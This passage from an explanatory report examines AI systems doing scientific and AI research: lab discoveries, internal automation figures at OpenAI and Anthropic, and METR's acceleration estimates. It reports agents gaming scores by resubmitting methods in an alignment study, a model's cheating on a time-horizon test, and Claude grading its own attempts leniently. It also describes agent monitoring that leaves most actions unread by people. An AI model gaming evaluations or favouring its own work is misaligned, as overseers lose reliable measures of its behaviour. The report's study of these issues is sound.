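As with the mathematics results, outsiders don't know how many failures accompanied these successes. Undark mentions a study in *Science Immunology* in which chatbots summarised the literature on vaccines accurately but failed to suggest insightful hypotheses or experiments. Chatbots are simpler than Robin or Co-Scientist, and they have improved since the study. But the study looked at an ordinary sample of suggestions rather than only the successful ones.

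### How accurate are Kosmos's reports?

Kosmos, a later FutureHouse system, uses data from experiments that people have already done and does no laboratory work itself. A scientist gives it a question and a dataset, and for up to 12 hours it alternates between reading papers and analysing the data. It then writes a report in which each statement cites a paper or a piece of its own code.

Those references make a report possible to audit. Its developers had scientists check 102 statements from three reports, and the scientists judged 79% of them accurate. The rate depended on the type of statement:

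| Basis of the statement | Judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Analysis of the data | 86% |
| The literature | 82% |
| A combination of the two, or an interpretation | 58% |

The least reliable statements are the ones a scientist would most want, because interpretations are where a new idea would appear. Errors also add up. Suppose that a conclusion depends on one statement of each type, and that the errors are independent. The chance that all three are accurate is:

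0.86 × 0.82 × 0.58 ≈ 0.41

So a reader who found each statement plausible would be wrong to trust the conclusion without checking it. Three reports are also a small sample, and the developers chose them.

The developers presented seven findings by Kosmos. Three matched results from preprints or unpublished manuscripts that Kosmos had not read during its run, and they considered the other four new. The rediscoveries help check the system because people already had the answers. Someone still has to test the new findings in a laboratory.

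### How a closed loop works

In the Robin project, people passed each lab result back to the software. A closed loop automates that step. Software proposes an experiment, robots run it, instruments measure the result, and the software updates its model of the problem and proposes the next experiment.

Suppose that a robot has to find the temperature at which a strain of yeast grows fastest. (The figures are invented.) It grows the yeast at 24, 30 and 36 degrees and measures growth rates of 0.30, 0.44 and 0.34 per hour. The software fits a parabola through the three points and calculates where it peaks:

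30 + (6 / 2) × (0.30 − 0.34) / (0.30 − 2 × 0.44 + 0.34) = 30.5

The 6 is the gap between the temperatures. So the robot tries 30.5 degrees next, and the software refits the curve with the new measurement. This process might reach an answer after five or six experiments, whereas testing every half degree from 20 to 40 would take 41.

This loop can vary only what its builders allowed. If the yeast is short of sugar, the robot will find the best temperature for underfed yeast and never try adding sugar. If the thermometer reads two degrees low, the loop will settle precisely on the wrong temperature. It also has no way to replace growth rate if that was the wrong thing to measure. A closed loop that photographed trees would have had the same problem with the street's warmth as the botany student, unless someone had given it thermometers.

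A language model can make the proposals much more varied. Ross King, who built the robot scientist Adam, and his colleagues at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden connected language-model agents to automated equipment that grows yeast and measures the chemicals in it. A logic program finds patterns in existing knowledge about yeast, and the agents turn these into hypotheses and experimental plans. The plans must use a fixed vocabulary and stay within what the equipment can do, which stops the agents from proposing experiments that make no sense.

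The researchers reported two new interactions. Spermine, a substance found in most cells, slowed the growth of yeast, and adding glutamate slowed it further. Another chemical, aminoadipate, partly protected yeast from formic acid. Both are hypotheses with laboratory support, though they would interest only yeast biologists. But people had chosen the organism, the equipment and the types of experiment.

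Most automated laboratories have been narrower than this. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues describe the first generation as hand-tuned systems that didn't work well with one another. They say the second generation is supposed to be safe, well coordinated and able to form hypotheses, but that its only concrete advance so far is better compatibility.

A loop can also misjudge the significance of correct measurements. A widely cited project in automated materials discovery had to publish a correction redefining its "novel" compounds as new to the platform that had predicted them, rather than new to science. The correction also removed one compound that had leaked from the training data. The robots may have made every powder correctly, but their measurements could not show whether anyone had made those powders before, which requires a search of the literature.

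Lila Sciences has raised about half a billion dollars for robotic "AI science factories", and Periodic Labs started with $300 million. But as of July 2026, several of the best-funded companies in this field had released little peer-reviewed evidence, according to Ferreira da Silva and colleagues.

### Proteins designed by Claude

AI is well suited to designing proteins that bind to a target, because software can generate and screen candidates cheaply and a laboratory can measure the result as a number. AI agents have designed nanobodies, a small kind of antibody, that bound to variants of the virus that causes COVID-19.

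In the August project, Anthropic gave Claude a protocol written by experts, and Claude used existing tools to generate, evaluate and refine protein designs. The testing company Adaptyv Bio then made and measured the proteins with automated systems and human operators. Claude's designs bound to 14 of 15 targets. Adaptyv says the designs would have won five of the six design competitions it had held for people.

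It bases this on affinity, or how tightly a protein binds. The usual measure, *K*, is the concentration at which half of the target has a protein attached, so a lower value means tighter binding. At a concentration *C*, the share of the target that is bound is roughly:

share = *C* / (*C* + *K*)

For a target called RBX1, Claude's best protein had a *K* of 3.9 nanomolar, compared with 25.7 nanomolar for the best protein from the earlier competition. At a concentration of 10 nanomolar, Claude's protein would bind 72% of the target molecules and the older one 28%.

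The former pharmaceutical executive Martin Shkreli called the work "not impressive" and said existing antibodies could often do the same job. His point about usefulness is fair, and Anthropic itself said that binders are not drugs. But Claude beat the entrants in the same company's competitions, which is a better comparison with humans than most claims about AI in biology include. Claude had the advantage of coming later, however, when the tools and the winning designs may have been better known.

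A second project, published on 20 October, shows how easily a binder can be misdescribed as a medicine. Citrini Research, an investment research firm with no scientists on its staff, worked with Anthropic and an unreleased version of Claude on proteins against scorpion venom. Citrini's account, which went viral, described an antidote. Infobae's *Una firma de inversión aseguró que la IA de Anthropic diseñó un* (2026) explains why specialists disagreed.

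Claude produced 318,484 designs in 64 hours and assessed them by computer against five toxins. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, akrep zehrine karşı 318 bin protein tasarladı* reports that Claude chose 180 for testing after an initial prompt and four follow-ups. The team helped it add another 31. The laboratories tested these 211 designs, about one in 1,500 of the total.

A protein counted as a success if it bound a toxin strongly enough, gave similar results in two outside laboratories and did not bind to an unrelated human protein. Of the 211 proteins, 17 passed (8%). Eleven of the 60 designed for a single toxin passed (18%). Six of the 151 designed for several toxins at once passed (4%), each against only one toxin. None of the 17 bound to the fifth toxin.

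A protein that binds to a toxin doesn't necessarily stop it from working. One of the best proteins competed in the tests with an antibody that neutralises the same toxin in mice, which is encouraging. But Citrini acknowledged in its post that no experiment had yet tested whether the proteins stop the toxin. Nobody had tested the designs in cells or animals, and the laboratories used manufactured toxins instead of real venom. Andreas Hougaard Laustsen-Kiel, an antibody researcher at the Technical University of Denmark, said that finding something that binds to a toxin is relatively easy, and that the hard part is turning it into a medicine.

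### The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme system

Claude had much more freedom in the biology project that Anthropic announced on 23 September. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the discovery as autonomous, with "only high-level direction from our scientists". Within days, a biologist in Copenhagen said his group had found the same thing first.

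The project concerned reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Biologists already use some as laboratory tools. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search public databases for "interesting new examples". About 950 agents worked for some 21 hours. According to Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, they started with more than 200,000 known reverse transcriptases, picked out about 3,500 candidates and wrote detailed reports on 20.

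One agent found repeating DNA next to an enzyme gene. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature before reporting to the scientists. Biologists first noticed CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing, because it also has a row of repeats. Anthropic named the new system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptase. It occurs mainly in viruses that infect bacteria.

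Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026) traces the enzyme to a 2021 paper, which had already identified it in a virus from pig farms but had not described the repeats or the gene next to them. Claude's contribution was to notice the repeats and realise that they might matter.

Anthropic's biologists did all the laboratory work. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that the repeats produce large amounts of RNA in separate short pieces during an infection. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that he would have been proud of such work as a doctoral student. The researchers have not shown that the enzyme is active, and they don't know what the system does for the virus.

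The biologist who objected, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen, first came across these enzymes in 2022, and his team had nicknamed them "jumbotrons". He says they had known about the repeats for more than a year but had not published anything. They regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre says the material he gave Claude on his private account included drafts of his dissertation and descriptions of these systems. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) republished the report that made his doubts widely known.

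Mestre says Anthropic may somehow have trained Claude on his team's work, or its scientists may have guided the search more than "autonomous discovery" suggests. He thinks the second explanation is more plausible and says he can't prove the first. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists have no access to them, and that it knew of no published description of ART. Mestre's work was unpublished, so the last point doesn't contradict him.

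One of Anthropic's experiments is relevant to the first explanation. The company gave the DNA to seven of its models and asked them to describe it. When the sequence was in the prompt, the four most capable models spotted the repeats in at least 90% of attempts. When the sequence was in files they had to open with analysis tools, one model's rate fell to 32%, often because it never read a stretch long enough to contain two repeats. The models can evidently spot the repeats if they read the DNA, so Claude didn't need Mestre's notes to find them.

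But the experiment doesn't rule out that his notes made Claude more likely to pick out the pattern as interesting. A better test would repeat the whole search with a capable model whose training ended before Mestre's team shared anything. If that model also put ART among its top 20, the suspicion would be much weaker.

The evidence for the second explanation is stronger. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) compares the company's statements with its technical report. According to the announcement, the scientists were involved only in the first prompt and the laboratory work. According to the technical report, the search ran without people, but afterwards "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Amodei's statement that Claude found the system "mostly, though not entirely" is closer to the report than the announcement is.

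Experts also chose what to search. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin points out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists, and that the lead author used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. People with that background would know that reverse transcriptases were worth searching.

Claude still took a broad instruction and decided for itself what was odd enough to report, which a supervisor would value in a doctoral student. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London calls this "a real shift" from analysing a given dataset. Sudre adds that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge. Anthropic's biologists had only begun that work.

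### Which results have other laboratories repeated or used?

The projects divide the work in different ways, but people chose the question, or at least the field to search, in all of them.

| Project | Question | Hypothesis or design | Laboratory work | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist at Imperial | Penadés's team | Co-Scientist | Penadés's team, independently | Penadés's team |
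| Robin | People chose the disease | Robin | People | Robin and people |
| Kosmos | People, with a dataset | Kosmos | None; the data already existed | Kosmos, with an audit by people |
| Chalmers yeast system | People chose the organism and methods | AI agents | Automated equipment | Software and people |
| Claude's scorpion proteins | Citrini and Anthropic | Claude, with some help | Two outside companies | People |
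| ART | Anthropic's biologists chose the enzyme family | Claude | Anthropic's biologists | Biologists, with Claude |

Co-Scientist and Kosmos have rediscovered results that people had not yet published. Co-Scientist, Robin, the Chalmers system and Claude have produced new hypotheses or designs that experiments supported. ART is harder to classify because the RNA measurements support the idea that the repeats do something, but if Mestre is right, the repeats had already been discovered.

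There is little evidence that other laboratories have repeated or used any of these results. The scorpion proteins had to pass in two laboratories, so a faulty instrument is unlikely to have produced the 17 successes. But both laboratories were working for the same project, and the test they repeated measured binding. A stronger test would be for a venom specialist with no stake in the outcome to try the proteins on living cells.

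ART may have the best independent support. If the Copenhagen group found the same repeats on its own, the pattern is very likely real. That same week, a team that included Stanford researchers also reported similar repeats beside a different family of enzymes, using a model trained only on DNA. None of this work shows what the repeats do.

AlphaFold's predictions of protein shapes won its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold learned from specialised data that scientists had collected over decades, and it answers one kind of question. It doesn't choose experiments or write papers, so it would score low on any scale of autonomy.

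Ferreira da Silva and colleagues found in July that each of the leading systems lacked a different part of the research process. The systems that reasoned most independently needed people to do the lab work. Those that made materials most independently faced disputes over whether the materials were new, and those that ran the whole process without people did so only on computers. Better reasoning may not be enough to combine these abilities in one system. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, says that biology will need robots for the "fiddly one-off experimental tasks" that a good student does almost by instinct, and that such robots aren't close. Anthropic is investing in hardware that would let Claude operate laboratory equipment safely, but Amodei said in September that "we aren't doing that today".

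## How much of their own research have AI companies automated?

AI companies' experiments consist of code, data and training runs, so agents can work on all three without robots. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published figures on how much of this work their agents do. In November, METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, published an outside assessment of whether agents are speeding up Anthropic's work.

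### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Sam Altman set OpenAI a deadline of September 2026 for an intern-level research assistant and March 2028 for a more capable AI researcher, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. On 6 September 2026 the company announced that it had met the first deadline. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a model.

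By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays (24.8 hours) for every workday of human labour in its research organisation, which is slightly more than one agent running round the clock for each person. eWeek points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Some of that running time may be waiting, and some of the work may be jobs that nobody would have bothered to do by hand.

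The median researcher's agents used more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices. That is more than $12,600 in a month of 21 working days, compared with the $10,000 a month that OpenAI reportedly planned to charge for a software agent in 2025.

Success rates are better evidence than running time. OpenAI reports that they generally rose from January to July for both short and long tasks. It had an agent classify the sessions and excluded those with an unclear outcome. But these rates count tasks that agents completed with human help, and over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

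A supervisor wouldn't mind that in an intern, since interns are supposed to ask for help. But a four-to-eight-hour task fits into one working day, while OpenAI's definition includes tasks that take several days, which presumably need more help.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by the kind of work. Agents now do more of every kind than in January, especially monitoring experiments and giving technical help, but high-level planning is still a minimal share of the text they produce. This share may understate their role in planning, because a decision to drop a project takes one sentence, while the project's code takes thousands of lines. Some of the most convincing evidence of automation is that attendance has fallen at the office hours several teams held for colleagues with broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding them.

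### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research and development (R&D) Claude does. The index uses a scale that Epoch AI devised, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works entirely alone.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the upper levels. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5 it would also find the problem to solve, and test and deploy the solution without anyone's involvement.

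Suppose a training run has slowed down. An engineer is using Claude at AL3 if she tells it which files to inspect, reads what it finds and tells it what to try next. She is using it at AL4 if she asks it to find and fix the cause, then checks the fix. A system at AL5 would notice the slowdown and fix it without being asked.

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August, up from less than 1% in February. It collaborated on at least another 64%, since more than 90% of the work was at AL3 (collaboration) or above. None of the measured work was at AL5.

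To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, including Slack messages and other documents, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). It sorted them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

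Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Claude Opus 5.5 graded its own FrontierPhysics attempts more generously than OpenAI's model did, and similar leniency here would raise Claude's levels. Gaps in the records could also favour Claude, because agents log everything they do, while researchers who settle a question over lunch may write nothing down. Having employees grade a random sample of the same tasks would show how large these errors are.

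Even if the ratings were perfect, the rise to 26% would not mean that Claude had become 26 times as capable in six months. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a moderately better model could have raised them all to AL4.

The word "supervises" can also refer to very different degrees of oversight. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint. Software checks their actions beforehand and blocks about one in 47,000. Another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. The engineer who set the task may also look at the result, but people can't be reading most of what the agents do.

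### Job titles as safety thresholds

AI companies' safety policies list the abilities in a model that call for stronger precautions. For AI research, some of these thresholds have been defined by job titles. Anthropic's threshold was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The threshold in OpenAI's 2025 framework was a model that helped OpenAI's staff as much as a mid-career research engineer would as an assistant. OpenAI chose a more senior role, but a model could meet its threshold without doing the whole job. Both companies have since revised their policies.

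Job titles are an easily understood measure of AI, but it is hard to test whether an AI meets one. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey of 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed the report's section on automated research and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that earlier research had shown people are bad at answering such questions.

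In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*, the reviewers raise a more basic problem with Anthropic's argument: AI could speed up research substantially before it fully automates any of it. Suppose that a project takes 100 hours, of which 60 go on writing code and running experiments and 40 on choosing what to try and interpreting the results. If agents do the first part six times as fast, the project takes:

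60 / 6 + 40 = 50 hours

The company's research now moves twice as fast, but the company still needs all its researchers. Progress may slow down again, because even if agents did the first part instantly, the project would still take 40 hours, so the gain could never exceed 100 / 40, or 2.5 times. To exceed that limit, the agents would have to take over some of the choosing and interpreting.

### Is Anthropic's research speeding up?

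METR later tried to measure how fast Anthropic was improving its models. From 12 August to 29 October, it had access to Anthropic's data on training, computing and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main conclusion, that in October Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considers this estimate very uncertain and thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

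Part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the finding that index scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Anthropic's own recent estimates were lower. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, in the newsletter thezvi, Anthropic's September system card (the safety report published with a model) for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speedup of at least 1.5. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR got a higher figure than the Haiku card because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. The newsletter concedes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, when Claude Mythos appeared, and otherwise continued at the same rate as before.

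METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the speedup to the use of AI, again with a lot of uncertainty. Taken literally, this means that if Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be 1.2 times the old pace without AI. Most of the benefit came from researchers using AI as an assistant. Staff told METR that fully autonomous contributions were still less important, though METR saw signs that this would change soon.

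Employees thought they had gained far more than that. In informal polls on Slack, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because speeding up an employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In the 100-hour project, a programmer could truthfully report a sixfold gain even though the project went only twice as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions an earlier estimate of this kind and points out that people also use AI for low-value tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done.

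Even a doubling may be too high. The benchmarks in the index favour tasks that are easy to check, which METR says may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast. Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's data as showing that its agents' horizons on real work are short and have grown slowly, which suggests that benchmark results and useful research can diverge. Naam and METR studied different companies and used different measures, so both may be right. Public time horizons don't resolve the question either, because METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted the model's cheating.

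Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to verify, but said that revealing the cause of the speedup would give other developers a roadmap. He also said that many of METR's conclusions match his own.

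Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had reasons to appear both fast and safe. METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's criticism that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

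Still, METR could see this data only because Anthropic invited it in. *When AI Builds AI*, from the think tank CSET, says that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, which may be easier to cross than one that requires replacing a researcher. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the company appeared to have crossed it already, judging by the report and the wording of the policy. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stands under the policy, in the weeks after 5 November.

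METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident and had changed its mind several times during the assessment. According to thezvi, a naive extrapolation suggests that AI will fully automate its own improvement in less than a year. It is naive because it takes a single year of acceleration, which METR can only estimate at between 1.3 and 3 times, and extends it to work that agents have barely begun to do.

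### The automated alignment researchers

Most of the agents in these figures were working on somebody else's idea. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) let agents choose their own ideas in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic, its fellows programme and UC Berkeley. The agents worked on alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. The study covers ten known failures, including deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

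For each failure, the agents try to retrain a small open model so that it misbehaves less. A run has these steps:

1. Four agents survey the literature.

2. Five research agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, each propose a method and write it up as a short paper before seeing any results.

3. An AI monitor reads the code. It rejects any method that copies a stronger model's answers, uses benchmark data or differs from its description.

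4. The agent trains the model for about 30 minutes on one processor.

5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result where all five agents can see it. The agents then try again, for up to 48 hours.

The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

share = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If a model scores 0.6 before training and 0.8 afterwards, the method has closed half of the gap to 1.0. Each failure has three to five benchmarks, and the program takes the geometric mean of the shares closed (it multiplies them and takes the root). A method that closes half the gap on two of three benchmarks and none of it on the other scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it one third. This stops agents from succeeding by improving on only one test.

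For each of the ten failures, the best method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times the size.

For comparison, Chen and his co-authors paid 28 researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures. The researchers had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average, and each had written a paper on one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Running five agents for 6.4 hours at about $4 an hour each would cost roughly $130, excluding the cost of processors, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours.

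Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents could learn from each result and try again. The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the best of many noisy measurements is usually partly due to luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without harming the model's other abilities. A researcher who saw that result would have changed the method and might have fixed the problem the same day.

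A fairer test would give the researchers the same 48 hours, processors and scores. They might still lose, because few people can run 150 experiments in two days. Chen and colleagues suggest dividing the work so that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods.

In 30 extra runs, agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, which is harder to explain away than the previous result. For this kind of problem, a supervisor's first suggestion gave no measurable benefit. The supervisor would still have had to decide which failure mattered and how to tell whether it had been fixed.

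The monitors confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a better score by chance, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to an AI building its successor. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the slightly stronger Opus 4.8, which had not been through most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The gap in overall behaviour could be much wider, because the audit covered only those ten failures and the agents had been optimising for it.

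### Why AI research may be easier to automate

An experiment in AI research is usually a program, so an agent can write it, run it, read the result and begin another within the hour. The literature is online, and another agent can copy the experiment exactly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the scale 15 months later.

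Many questions in the field can also be answered with a number. An agent working to reduce deception can train a model, measure how often it lies and keep whatever helps. Having such a measure seems to matter more than the subject. Opus 4.8 outdid the 28 researchers' ideas on an AI research project where it had a score to improve, but it also wrote the two AI research papers that experts rejected in the shadow evaluations, where it had to decide what would count as a finding.

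Anthropic similarly describes Claude as strong on well-specified experiments and weaker at choosing goals. So the speed of the field as a whole depends on how much of its work people can score, and some of that work may be hard to score. Chen and colleagues warn that the most serious failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each experiment would take days instead of half an hour. New kinds of failure have no benchmark. Progress on alignment could then fall behind progress on capability, where feedback is easier to get.

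Agents might also produce alignment research that looks right but is wrong. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that honest mistakes are dangerous even if no agent deliberately sabotages the work. Many alignment tasks have no clear measure of success and are hard for people to supervise, so agents and people may miss the same systematic errors. A company that missed such an error would train and release its next model in the mistaken belief that it was safe, whereas a company that had found no way to make the model safe would at least know it had a problem.
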